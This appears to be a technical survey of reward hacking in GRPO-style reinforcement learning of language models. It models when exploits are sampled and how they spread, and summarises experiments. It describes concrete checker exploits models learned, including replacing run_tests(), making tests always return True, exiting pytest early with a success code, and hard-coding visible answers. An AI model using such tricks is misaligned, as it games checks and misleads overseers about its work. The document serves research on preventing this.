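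For very large groups, Bay and Yearick give the extra weight as 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 2 for a task solved half the time and about 4.6 for one solved 5% or 95% of the time. On Big-Math, problems with pass rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 would supply 24.7% of the total update with this extra weight and 13.9% without it. With groups of eight the difference was smaller, 17.0% against 14.3%, because so many groups on these problems add nothing to the update.

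### What newer methods do

Two 2025 variants of GRPO handle σ differently. Dr. GRPO subtracts the average reward but doesn't divide by σ. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that this matches the older method RLOO up to a constant factor. RLOO compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others. DAPO keeps the division but discards groups whose rollouts all earn the same reward and samples more tasks to replace them.

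Bay and Yearick compared the three rules in a simulation of 6,000 tasks, each reduced to a single adjustable pass rate. After 150 steps, GRPO had raised the average pass rate of the initially hardest quarter to 0.99 and Dr. GRPO to 0.88. DAPO was fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. The simulation had no exploits. If most passes on the hardest tasks had been exploits, the rules would have made those more common instead, and GRPO probably faster than Dr. GRPO.

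Removing the division has not consistently improved training. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing it helped when a learned model gave noisy rewards but made little difference in mathematics with yes-or-no rewards. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. Averaged over five runs, accuracy was similar with and without the division (30.2% and 29.3%), but removing it cut correct formatting from 76% to 0%. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that a model trained to state probabilities became overconfident with the division and stayed calibrated without it. The rewards there could take many values, so the division could change which answer training favored even on a single question. These results cover accuracy, diversity, formatting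 and calibration, so it is still uncertain how much the division speeds up reward hacking in real training.

Other methods try to get an update from silent groups. *EP-GRPO* (2026) surveys several, including methods that build advantages from the model's uncertainty about each token, add a learned bias to the advantage, or have a language model repair failed attempts and train on the repaired versions. Bay and Yearick mention another that compares each reward with a constant instead of the group average. A constant is a valid baseline for yes-or-no rewards, so this method gets an update from a group of failures without changing the average direction of the updates.

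*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) instead makes the task easier. On its hard problems, a model trained with ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of them within 16 attempts. The method gives the model just enough of the beginning of a known solution to bring its pass rate close to a target. This raises *p*, which also weakens the incentive to exploit the checker. In the table above, raising *p* from 0.01 to 0.5 cuts the expected advantage of an exploit attempt from 3.3 to 0.8. The model still has to learn to solve the problem without this help.

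### Partial credit

A checker for code usually runs many tests, so a developer can reward the fraction of tests passed. If an honest attempt passes every test 2% of the time but passes 40% of the tests on average, this raises its expected reward from 0.02 to 0.4. Attempts in a group without a full pass then usually get different rewards, so fewer groups give no training signal.

The comparison between strategies now depends on their average rewards instead of their pass rates. Against an exploit with *q* = 0.9, the gap shrinks from 0.88 to 0.5, so training still favors the exploit but moves toward it more slowly. Partial credit can also reward exploits that would otherwise earn nothing. The table shows a hypothetical task with ten tests, five of which appear in the instructions.

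| Strategy | Reward only for passing all tests | Reward for fraction passed |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| Rewriting the test file, which works 30% of the time and otherwise crashes | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hard-coding the answers to the five visible tests | 0 | 0.5 |

Training favors rewriting the test file when rewards are all-or-nothing. With partial credit, honest attempts earn more than rewriting the test file, but hard-coding the visible answers earns even more.

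On a hard task, GRPO's normalization can also give a slight improvement as much influence as a complete solution. If fifteen rollouts pass no tests and one passes a single test out of twenty, that rollout's reward is only 0.05, but after division by σ its advantage is 3.87, the same as for a lone full pass.

#### Why training can stall on a partly correct answer

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied how partial rewards affect learning. In their simplified model, each possible response *y* has its own score, a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities π(*y*), and the score changes during training at the rate

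$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

where *r*(*y*) is the response's reward and *V* is the current average reward. A common response with a modest reward can therefore gain faster than a rare one with a high reward. Suppose a partly correct answer earns 0.5 and has a probability of 0.3, a fully correct answer earns 1 and has a probability of 0.01, and everything else earns 0. The average reward is 0.16. The score of the partial answer grows at 0.3 × 0.34 = 0.102 and that of the full answer at 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.0084, so the worse answer gains twelve times as fast.

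Shang and colleagues prove that training can then stall. If the mediocre response starts out much more common than the best one, the best response loses probability until the model gives the mediocre response almost every time. By then nearly all responses earn the same reward, so the gradient almost vanishes. In a simulation with rewards of 1 for the best response, 0.8 for the mediocre one and −1 for the rest, the model stalled on the mediocre response. When the mediocre response earned −1 instead, the model moved directly to the best one.

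The extra training time grows without limit as the best response gets rarer, but the guaranteed slowdown is a modest factor. If the best response starts with probability π₀, training takes at least on the order of π₀^(−14/13) with the mediocre reward and at most on the order of 1/π₀ without it. For π₀ of one in a million, ignoring constants, these bounds differ by a factor of only about three. The proof also assumes exact gradients, a single task and responses that don't influence each other. When the good and mediocre responses are similar, learning one can help with the other, and Shang and colleagues show that partial credit may even be necessary. An almost correct program is probably similar enough to the correct one to help in this way, while a list of hard-coded answers is not.

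They tested the idea by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two instructions in the same response, one of which might be to start with a verb. They sampled 96 responses to each prompt and trained for 1,000 steps. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 only for following both. When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. Experiments with a Llama and an OLMo model gave similar results.

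However, the all-or-nothing reward was unreliable. In the main setting, the model learned both instructions in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest, depending on whether training sampled enough fully correct responses. When the model initially followed both instructions about equally often, partial credit and all-or-nothing rewards both usually worked. Some other pairs of instructions were easy to learn with partial credit but impossible with all-or-nothing rewards, often because the model almost never followed both at the start.

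#### Partial credit for code

Test results are also an unreliable measure of how close a program is to being correct. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 3,521 programming problems with both partial-credit and all-or-nothing rewards. Partial credit sped up learning early in training but did not lead to a better final model. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO solved 40.9% of test problems on the first attempt with partial credit and 40.6% with all-or-nothing rewards. Within 16 attempts, it solved 55.6% with partial credit and 57.6% with all-or-nothing rewards.

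To find out why, Li and colleagues took 392 problems on which no rollout in the group had passed every test. They applied one small update based on partial credit and found that it barely raised the likelihood of a known correct solution. They then had another language model, DeepSeek-R1, sort the wrong answers into those a small fix could repair and those that used a different algorithm, ran too slowly to finish or were fitted to the tests. In 116 of the 318 problems that had both kinds, the best-scoring answer of the second kind passed more tests than the best-scoring repairable one. In one example, a brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before running out of time, and so received a higher reward than an answer closer to the correct method.

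Models can also learn to collect partial credit without attempting the problem. *Agnostics* (2025) trained Qwen 3 4B to write programs in the language Lua, with a reward of 0.2 for any program that ran without error but gave the wrong output. The models often announced a "draft" and submitted a program that only printed a fixed string such as "0". They solved fewer problems than a comparison model. Comparing expected rewards predicts this behavior when honest programs often crash. For example, if an honest attempt passes 2% of the time, gives a wrong output 50% of the time and crashes otherwise, its expected reward is 0.12, while printing "0" reliably earns 0.2.

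Some reward designs make it easier to earn reward without attempting the task. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a program 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 if it also runs without error and 0.6 if it also prints anything, so a one-line program can earn 0.6. *RefineRL* (2026) squares the fraction of tests a program passes before its first failure, so passing the first half earns 0.25 instead of 0.5. This makes partial solutions and hard-coded answers less attractive but does not rule them out.

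Partial credit is most useful when full passes almost never occur. Shang and colleagues cite work in which training with partial credit first and all-or-nothing rewards second worked better than using all-or-nothing rewards from the start, because the initial model almost never gave a fully correct answer. Li and colleagues tried the same order, with partial credit for the first 256 of 768 steps, and found no clear gain, with 57.8% of problems solved within 16 attempts. Their models could already solve many of the training problems. In both main runs, the model solved about 2,700 of the 3,521 at least once, so most problems gave some reward signal.

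The developer also has to keep the model from faking the evidence for partial credit. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) gave credit for steps such as loading data and training a model, which it detected from messages the program printed. A separate copy of the language model inserted the print statements, because the copy being trained could otherwise have learned to print the messages without doing the steps.

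## An exploit must be sampled before it can be reinforced

An exploit can't be reinforced if the model never tries it, no matter how much more often it would pass than an honest attempt. Every rollout is then an honest attempt, and the update is the same as it would be without the loophole. A harder task widens the gap between *q* and *p*, but it doesn't produce the first exploit, which has to come from chance or from something the model learned before reinforcement learning began.

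### The LeetCode experiment

The running example's starting value, *e* = 0.0009, comes from *Steering RL Training* (December 2025), in which Aria Wong, Josh Engels and Neel Nanda trained Qwen3-4B on 992 medium and hard LeetCode problems. The model initially solved about 20% of them. The researchers wanted exploits to emerge from training alone, so they didn't ask the model to exploit the checker or show it examples of exploits.

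The checker called a function named run_tests(), which ran the model's code on test cases and raised an error if one failed. With the loophole switched on, a response could define its own run_tests(), which replaced the checker's version. If the replacement did nothing, the response passed, however bad its solution was. The only clue to this in the prompt was that the solution "will be evaluated by calling a function called run_tests()".

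To classify the responses, the experimenters ran each one against the original tests and looked for a replacement run_tests().

| Category | What the response does |
|---|---|
| Correct | Solves the problem and leaves run_tests() alone |
| Correct, attempted reward hack | Solves the problem and also replaces run_tests() |
| Reward hacking | Passes its own run_tests() but fails the original tests |
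| Attempted reward hacking | Replaces run_tests() but fails even its own version |
| Incorrect | Fails the original tests and leaves run_tests() alone |

Three of the five categories involve replacing the function, and together they correspond to *e*. The two-strategy model does not represent correct responses that also attempt a hack.

Training used GRPO for 200 steps. Each step sampled 16 responses to each of 16 problems, 256 in total. A pass earned 3 points, and correctly formatted code earned another 0.5. The model answered without a separate chain of thought.

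After about 80 to 100 steps, reward hacking responses outnumbered correct ones in every run. Outnumbering correct responses is a looser criterion than the usual definition of onset, which requires exploits to make up half of all responses. If a fifth of responses are correct, exploits meet the looser criterion when they make up slightly more than a fifth.

On held-out problems, the trained models gave reward hacking responses 79% of the time. Another 14% of responses were correct but also replaced the test function, so about 93% tried to override the checker. Some returned from run_tests() without testing anything. Others printed the results instead of checking them, or wrote wrong test cases to match their wrong solution. The evaluation used other names for the function, such as verify_answer, so the models had learned more than to write "run_tests".

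These figures also give a rough value for *q*. If 93% of all responses replaced the function and passed, then at least 93% of the attempts to replace it passed, so the running example's *q* = 0.9 is realistic for the trained model. The rare attempts early in training may have failed more often.

The experimenters also trained the model on the same problems without the loophole and without mentioning an evaluation function in the prompt. The resulting models exploited the checker in about 0% of responses. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that this training also made the model far better at solving problems. So the model could learn from these problems honestly, and the exploit displaced that learning when the loophole was open.

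That paper, which also appeared at ICML, repeated the experiment with ten random seeds and 400 steps, and all ten runs ended in reward hacking. An earlier conference version, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, added a second environment in which a model giving medical advice earned partial reward for agreeing with the patient.

In one extra run, the prompt also explained that run_tests() checks the answers and raises an error when a test fails. The trained model then hacked about 21% of the time instead of 79%. Because hacking still emerged, the experimenters take this as evidence that the model wasn't merely confused about what the function is for. But the drop suggests that the vaguer prompt made the exploit easier to find or easier to spread, and a single run isn't enough to determine which.

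### How long discovery takes

If each response is an exploit attempt with probability *e*, the chance of at least one attempt among *N* rollouts is

$$1-(1-e)^N$$

At *e* = 0.0009, a step of 256 rollouts has about a 21% chance of containing at least one exploit attempt. The first attempt should appear after about five steps on average, and the chance of seeing one within 20 steps is 99%. Discovery took up only a small part of the 80 to 100 steps in the LeetCode experiment, and exploits became more common over the rest.

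If the exploit is much rarer, whether a run learns it depends on whether the run ever samples it. A 200-step run samples 51,200 responses, so an exploit with a probability of one in a million per response has about a 5% chance of appearing at all. In the other 19 out of 20 runs, the training log would look the same as if the checker had no loophole, even on tasks where honest attempts always fail. A run would need about 2,700 steps for an even chance of sampling the exploit once.

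The number of rollouts per step therefore matters more for a rare exploit than for a common one. Doubling the batch to 512 nearly doubles the chance of finding the one-in-a-million exploit during a 200-step run, but it barely changes the outcome for an exploit that already appears every few steps.

These calculations hold *e* at its starting value until the first exploit appears. Training can change *e* before then, because updates that reinforce honest solutions also make similar responses more likely. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied rewards that were biased toward particular patterns in an answer. Reward hacking began between step 68 and step 478, and it began later for patterns that were less strongly associated with real success at the task. A plausible reason is that reinforcing good answers also reinforces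 the patterns common in them, while the model has to find unrelated patterns separately.

Deng and colleagues found that the starting rate alone does not predict the onset, because the training recipe and chance also affect it. *Steering RL Training* gives an example of chance affecting the outcome. In one run, the experimenters added a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time and took away the 3 points from any response it flagged. Around step 50, the monitor missed a few exploits, which briefly raised the average reward of exploits above the overall average. By about step 100, exploits made up about 20% of rollouts, enough for their average reward to settle near its expected value of 0.8. That was still more than the 0.5 earned by a well-formatted wrong answer, and the run ended with a high rate of reward hacking.

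The same experiments tested more directly whether reward hacking grows when exploits are left out of the update. In some runs, the training program used the original tests to identify every reward hacking response and dropped it before the update. After training, 0.9% of responses were reward hacks, compared with about 79% without intervention. However, responses that solved the problem and also replaced run_tests() still earned full reward, and attempts to replace the function kept becoming more common. Penalizing the exploits instead of dropping them kept the reward hacking rate at about 0%.

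### From the first exploit to half of all responses

Once exploits appear, the two-strategy model can give the time they take to spread. Under the ordinary gradient, with a learning rate of 1, the exploit propensity grows at the rate (*q* − *p*)[*e*(1 − *e*)]² derived earlier. Integrating from a starting value *e*₀ to one half gives the takeover time

$$T_{\text{plain}} = \frac{1}{q-p}\left[\frac{1}{e_0}-\frac{1}{1-e_0}+2\ln\frac{1-e_0}{e_0}\right]$$

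The *natural gradient* is an alternative update that measures the size of a step by how much it changes the model's probabilities, not its parameters. In this model it cancels one of the two factors of *e*(1 − *e*), which leaves

$$\frac{de}{dt} = (q-p)\,e(1-e), \qquad T_{\text{natural}} = \frac{1}{q-p}\ln\frac{1-e_0}{e_0}$$

The table gives both times for an unsolvable task, with *p* = 0 and *q* = 0.9, next to the chance of discovery.

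| Starting propensity | Chance of an attempt in a 200-step run | Takeover time, ordinary gradient | Takeover time, natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | nearly 100% | 120 | 5.1 |
| 0.0009 | nearly 100% | 1,250 | 7.8 |
| 0.00001 | 40% | 111,000 | 12.8 |
| 0.000001 | 5% | 1,110,000 | 15.4 |

Under the ordinary gradient, takeover time is roughly proportional to 1/*e*₀, so an exploit that is initially 900 times rarer takes about 900 times as long to take over. Under the natural gradient, it takes only twice as long. The equations describe the average update, so they give a takeover time even for exploits that a real run would probably never sample.

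The unit of time depends on the learning rate, so the times can't be read as numbers of training steps. A trained network probably resembles neither equation. Its average gradient contains the factor *e*, since rare exploits seldom appear in a batch. But training usually uses an optimizer such as AdamW, which Wong and colleagues used, that divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. This strengthens weak signals and moves training some way toward the natural gradient. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also strengthens the signal from a single exploit that passes on a task the model otherwise fails.

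Networks also differ from both equations in using one set of parameters for every task, which mattered a great deal in the LeetCode run. By step 100, training had drawn 1,600 problems from a set of 992, or about 1.6 draws per problem. At the starting propensity, only about one in 70 groups of 16 rollouts contains an exploit attempt. If the model had needed to discover the exploit separately for each problem, most problems would still have been free of exploits at step 100. Instead, exploits outnumbered correct solutions across the batch. A few discoveries must have raised the exploit propensity on problems where the model had never tried the exploit.

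Learning an exploit on one problem can plausibly make it more likely on others, because replacing run_tests() takes the same few lines of code on every problem, while each honest solution is different. Each time the exploit passes, training pushes the model toward nearly the same text. A takeover time calculated for one isolated task can therefore be far too long for a general exploit, though it may be more realistic for an exploit that works on only one problem, such as hard-coding its answers.

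#### When a wrong reward makes almost no difference

Shang and colleagues prove a general version of the claim that rare exploits barely affect training. They compare two runs that start from the same model and use rewards that differ only on some set of responses *Z*. In this case, *Z* could be the exploits, which earn a reward in one run and nothing in the other. Let Δ be the largest difference between the two rewards on *Z*, and let *B* be the length of the longest feature vector that the model uses to represent a response. If the starting probability of *Z* satisfies

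$$\pi_0(Z) \le \frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\,\exp(10B^2T)}$$

then up to time *T* the two models' probabilities stay within ε of each other. The distance here is the total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that the two models assign to any set of responses. The proof first shows that *Z* can grow only slowly while its probability is low, and then that such a small *Z* hardly changes the gradient.

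Shang and colleagues' model uses exact gradients, so every possible response contributes to training, yet a rare exploit can still have little effect. This is a stronger result than the common explanation that rare responses are harmless because training seldom samples them.

The guarantee holds only for a bounded time, and the allowed starting probability shrinks exponentially as *T* grows. It is also cautious, as the running example shows. The two-strategy model fits the theorem's setting if the exploit has a feature value of 1/2 and the honest attempt −1/2, so that *B* = 1/2. With *e*₀ = 0.0009 and Δ = 0.9, the theorem guarantees that the two runs' exploit propensities differ by at most one half until about time 2.8, but the exploit actually takes over at about time 1,250 under the ordinary gradient. The theorem gives a sufficient condition for safety over a short time, and failing to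 meet it doesn't mean that an exploit will spread.

The proof also can't guarantee that a real run will avoid the exploit, because it covers only a single prompt and a model whose response scores are linear in its parameters. In the LeetCode run, the exploit spread across prompts despite a starting probability of only 0.09%.

The theorem also applies to honest passes. On a very hard task, correct solutions are improbable too, so rewarding them may make almost no difference within a bounded time. In the running example with *p* = 0.001, a step of 256 rollouts contains on average 0.26 honest passes and 0.21 exploit passes. The model is about as likely to produce one as the other, even though an exploit attempt passes 900 times as often as an honest attempt.

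### Exploits learned before reinforcement learning

Before reinforcement learning, developers often use *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate sample answers, often written by a stronger *teacher* model. If some of those answers exploit a checker, the model may start reinforcement learning with a much higher exploit propensity than it otherwise would.

Khalifa and colleagues tested this in Countdown-Code, the environment with an editable test file. They first trained eight models with reinforcement learning directly. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to exploit the checker. The other six got better at the arithmetic puzzle, although rewriting the test file would have earned them full reward on every puzzle.

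Khalifa and colleagues then had OpenAI's o4-mini write about 16,000 sample solutions. When o4-mini couldn't find an answer, it sometimes cheated, for example by making the test function always return True. As is common practice, they kept only the samples that passed the checker, which left 15,599. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, were exploits. The filter did not remove them because an exploit passes the checker without solving the task.

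After fine-tuning on these samples, the six models still started reinforcement learning with hacking rates close to zero. The rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B then rose to between 80% and 90% during training and exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in the models' earlier training may explain why some models' rates stayed low.

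A control experiment shows that the exploit samples were responsible. Khalifa and colleagues removed them from the data, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the rest and repeated the same reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the share of puzzles the model really solved rose to about 78%, the highest in any condition. The checker was as easy to exploit as before, so the reward comparison had not changed, but the model no longer started with a tendency to produce the exploit.

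The fine-tuning data also influenced which exploit the model used. The 7-billion-parameter model that rewrote the test file had learned from a teacher that sometimes did the same. The 3-billion-parameter model that changed the target number found its exploit through reinforcement learning alone. Training amplified whichever exploit the model already produced.

In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues kept the fine-tuning set at 2,000 samples and made exploits 5%, 10% or 20% of it. In all three small models they tested, hacking started earlier with 10% or 20% exploits than with 5%. In two of the models, 5% also led to less hacking at the end. In Qwen2.5-3B, for example, hacking leveled off at about 19% with 5% exploits and at 45% or more with the higher shares.

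The share of exploits in the fine-tuning data seems to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B hacked less than 20% of the time after fine-tuning on nearly 200 exploits among 15,599 samples, but about 80% of the time after fine-tuning on 100 exploits among 2,000. The two sets also differ in size and total training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the share. The result still fits the number of exploits each student would be expected to sample. A student that copied exploits at the teacher's rate of 1.2% would produce about three in every 256 rollouts, compared with about thirteen at a rate of 5%.

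Exploits can also come from knowing how a checker works. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four open models on difficult programming contest problems. The checker used pytest, a standard testing tool. A submission could trick it by ending the test program early with a success code, returning an object that compares as equal to anything, or adding a configuration file that makes failed tests show as passed.

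In one setting, the system prompt described these tricks. In another, the models read synthetic documents about the testing environment before reinforcement learning, and the prompt never mentioned reward hacking. All four models learned to exploit the checker in both settings. Prohibiting the tricks in the prompt delayed and reduced the exploits but didn't prevent them.

As in Countdown-Code, the models ended up using different exploits. In the setting with synthetic documents, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly ended the test program early, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly added the configuration file. All three had the same checker, so the difference probably comes from which exploit each model tried more often at first or could carry out more reliably.

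### Easy tasks are missing from most experiments

Researchers can study reward hacking only if it happens, so they often choose tasks that make it likely. In *Steering RL Training*, the team removed every problem that the model solved in all 16 attempts. They explain that the set had to be large enough for the model to learn without a loophole, but hard enough to induce reward hacking within a reasonable number of steps. Hu and colleagues used a filtered subset of hard problems, and when the prompt included the tricks, the share of submissions that passed a stricter checker stayed near zero. These choices make exploits easy to study but leave little evidence about what happens when honest attempts usually succeed.

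Wong and colleagues provide one of the few comparisons. They built two easier training sets of the same size as their standard one. The model initially solved 20% of the standard set, 38% of the medium set and 49% of the easy set. Without a monitor, all runs on the standard set ended in reward hacking, compared with 60% on the easy set. Hacking also started about 70 steps later on average on the easy set, and the resulting models solved about 4 percentage points more of the test problems.

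From the basic comparison alone, we would not expect so many runs to stay honest. With *q* = 0.9, the gap between the two pass rates is 0.7 on the standard set and 0.41 on the easy one. In the two-strategy model, the exploit takes 1.7 times as long to take over with the smaller gap, but it still does. Wong and colleagues extended the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps to see whether the hacking was just late, and the rates changed very little.

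The averages hide some of the difference, because the easy set includes problems that the model already solved every time, where an exploit has no advantage over an honest attempt. But the easy set's average of 49% is far below the 90% at which the basic argument predicts that training would favor honest work. The argument therefore predicts that training would favor the exploit on most of the easy set too. The experiment doesn't show what the same loophole would do on problems that the model nearly always solves.

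## A race between learning to solve and learning to exploit

Fixed pass rates leave out the model's improvement with practice, which may explain why 40% of Wong and colleagues' runs on the easy set stayed honest. Each correct solution that training reinforces can raise *p*. If *p* overtakes *q* before exploits have spread, training starts to favor honest attempts, even on tasks where it first favored the exploit.

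### Two quantities that grow at once

The two-strategy model needs one more parameter to include this. Let *v* be the model's skill, and let a logistic function turn it into the honest pass rate:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-v)}$$

Expected reward is still (1 − *e*)*p* + *eq*, but training can now raise it in two ways. With a learning rate of 1 for both parameters, they change at the rates

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = (1-e)\,p\,(1-p), \qquad \frac{du}{dt} = e\,(1-e)\,(q-p)$$

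This extension of the earlier model is illustrative, and its numbers don't come from an experiment. The first equation includes the factor 1 − *e* because only honest attempts teach the model to solve the task. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) makes skill grow slowly when honest attempts almost always fail, just as exploits spread slowly when the model rarely tries them.

While exploits are rare, the time that skill needs to raise the honest pass rate from *p*₀ to *p*₁ is

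$$T_{\text{skill}} = G(p_1) - G(p_0), \qquad G(p) = 2\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{1-p} - \frac{1}{p}$$

The table compares this with the exploit's takeover time in the running example, where *q* = 0.9 and the starting propensity is 0.0009. Each time is calculated with the other quantity fixed at its starting value.

| Starting honest pass rate | Honest passes per exploit pass at the start | Time for *p* to reach 0.9 | Time for exploits to reach half of responses | First to arrive |
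|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 62 | 38 | 1,320 | honest skill |
| 0.005 | 6.2 | 223 | 1,260 | honest skill |
| 0.001 | 1.2 | 1,030 | 1,250 | honest skill |
| 0.0005 | 0.6 | 2,030 | 1,250 | exploit |

A model that initially solves the task once in 20 attempts learns to solve it reliably before it learns to exploit the checker. By the time its honest pass rate reaches 0.9, its exploit propensity has risen from 0.0009 to at most 0.00093. If the model initially solves the task only once in 2,000 attempts, it learns to exploit first, and its honest pass rate has only reached about 0.0013 when exploits make up half of its responses.

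While *p* and *e* are both small, *p* grows at a rate of about *p*² and *e* at a rate of about *qe*². Growth of this kind is slow for a long time and then suddenly fast. The fast rise comes after about 1/*p*₀ units for skill and 1/(*qe*₀) units for the exploit, so skill rises first if *p*₀ is larger than *qe*₀, which is 0.00081 here. Because *p*₀ and *qe*₀ are the frequencies of the two kinds of pass at the start of training, the kind that is more common at first is roughly the one that rises first. The crossover at *p* = *q* is 0.9, more than 1,000 times higher than this threshold.

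The exact turning point depends on the optimizer. Under the natural gradient, which strengthens rare signals, it falls from a starting pass rate of about 0.0008 to about 0.0003. It also depends on the learning rates of skill and the exploit propensity. If skill's learning rate is ten times lower, the turning point is about ten times higher, around 0.008.

#### When honest work can't overtake the exploit

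Honest solving can win only if *p* can rise above *q*. But *p* may be capped below *q* because some problems are beyond the model or because the checker rejects some correct solutions. If the checker rejects 15% of correct solutions, *p* can't exceed 0.85, and *q* − *p* is always at least 0.05. The exploit propensity then rises throughout training, and exploits take over after at most about 22,500 units. A higher cap delays this, but exploits still win eventually if the cap is below *q*.

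Losing the race is also nearly irreversible. In the equations, skill keeps growing after the exploit takes over, but only in proportion to the shrinking share of honest attempts. In the last row of the table, that share would fall to about one in 10³⁰⁰ before *p* caught up with *q*. A real run would stop sampling honest attempts long before then.

When learning to solve wins the race, the model still keeps a small propensity to exploit. Once *p* exceeds *q*, training reduces this propensity, but very slowly while exploits are rare. Even if the honest pass rate were 1, halving a propensity of 0.0009 would take about 11,000 units. The model would still produce the exploit occasionally if training later moved to harder tasks.

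The race model is too optimistic about the LeetCode experiment. The language model started with *p* of about 0.2 and *e* of 0.0009, so the race model predicts that honest skill would reach 0.9 in about 20 units and the exploit in about 1,600. Yet exploits took over in every run. One likely reason is that the exploit transfers between problems much more easily than honest skill does. For this alone to explain the result, honest learning would have to be about 80 times slower than the race model assumes. The other likely reason is that many medium and hard problems may have stayed out of reach for a 4-billion-parameter model however long it practiced.

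### Rewarding skill or paying at random

Bottman and Oblomkov directly tested whether improving skill can preserve honest behavior. On their logic puzzles, they compared the usual reward, *b* for a bluff and *r* for a valid honest attempt, with a lottery that gives honest attempts *r* at random, with probability equal to the starting model's success rate. The two rewards have the same expected value at the start of training, but the lottery does not reward improvement.

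The table shows their results for a 3-billion-parameter model that started with a success rate of 0.77. The second column gives *b*/*r*, the success rate at which an honest attempt earns as much as a bluff. A run counts as honest if the model gave the honest verdict on at least 60% of the relevant puzzles at the last evaluation.

| Starting value of *pr*/*b* | Success rate needed to match the bluff | Honest runs with the checker | Honest runs with the lottery |
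|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| 0.93 | 0.83 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 1.07 | 0.72 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |

At a ratio of 0.95, bluffing starts with the higher expected reward, and at first the model bluffed more. The share of honest verdicts fell below 50% in all four runs with the checker, and to 6% in one of them. But the success rate of honest attempts kept rising, and by step 160 the model gave the honest verdict on 68% to 85% of the puzzles. In the four lottery runs, it did so on at most 1%.

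A model could also raise its success rate by attempting only the puzzles it finds easy. To check this, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the success rate of the late attempts with the starting model's success rate on the same puzzles. Of the 12-point rise, about 11 points came from improvement and about 1 from choosing easier puzzles.

Practice was enough for solving to beat bluffing only in a narrow range of ratios, and a ceiling on the model's success rate could explain why. In the runs at a ratio of 0.95, the success rate rose only from 0.77 to between 0.86 and 0.87. That is enough to beat bluffing at ratios of 0.93 and 0.95, but far short of the 0.97 needed at 0.80. If 0.87 is about the best this model can do, solving can't beat bluffing below a ratio of about 0.89, however long the model trains.

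Bottman and Oblomkov also built a simulation of the race. As in the two-variable model, skill grows in proportion to the share of responses that are honest attempts, up to a limit. They fitted the simulation's constants on runs outside the narrow range, then simulated the runs inside it. The predicted chance of staying honest was 0 at a ratio of 0.80, between 0.15 and 0.59 at 0.93, and 1 at 0.95, which fits the results in the table. Runs close to the threshold can look alike for the first 30 steps and still end differently, so the simulation predicts only the odds.

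They made a second prediction before seeing the results, for harder puzzles at a ratio of 0.92. The simulation gave each of three runs a 4% to 13% chance of ending honest, and none did. The share of honest verdicts in these runs fell to between 4% and 15% by step 40 and recovered to between 20% and 47% by step 160, while all three lottery runs ended near zero. The simulation predicted the winner correctly but underestimated how far that share would fall. All this evidence comes from one small model on artificial puzzles.

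#### Why a collapse can be permanent

Under the honest verdict, the model's situation resembles a *rising bandit*. In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. In the rising version, an option's payoff grows the more often the player chooses it. Honest attempts under a checker work this way because the model gets better at them only by trying. The lottery instead gives them a fixed payoff. Once the model stops making honest attempts, their payoff stops rising, and no group of rollouts contains an honest attempt to reinforce.

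A test on school mathematics shows how completely this can stop a model from trying to solve problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model earned 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. The certain reward for "I don't know" competes with trying to solve the problem, as a bluff does, although admitting ignorance is not an exploit. The starting model answered correctly about 70% of the time.

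With a penalty that made trying worthwhile above 75% accuracy, the model passed 75% within 40 steps and still answered 94% of the held-out problems at the end. When the threshold was 90%, its accuracy reached only 77% to 80% before it stopped trying. It then answered "I don't know" on at least 99% of the held-out problems, including every one that it had solved in all eight attempts before training. It gave up even on those because its tendency to give up was shared across all problems.

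Early in a race, the same sharing can slow a model's progress at solving tasks honestly. Half of Bottman and Oblomkov's code tasks were correct programs, for which "correct" is the right verdict. Reinforcing that verdict also made the model more likely to call buggy programs correct. At a ratio of 1.25, where honest attempts earn more than bluffs, the share of buggy programs that one model identified fell from 66% to 0% by step 30 and recovered only to 39% by step 100. When they trained the model on buggy programs alone, in a single run, this dip disappeared, but the model ended up calling every correct program buggy.

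#### Paying more at first

If a model needs time to build skill, a developer can give it a head start. Bottman and Oblomkov trained the puzzle model for 100 steps at a generous ratio of 3.0, which raised its success rate from 0.77 to 0.87, and then cut the ratio to 0.95. Its share of honest verdicts stayed between 89% and 99%, whereas a model trained at 0.95 from the start had at first fallen to between 6% and 48%.

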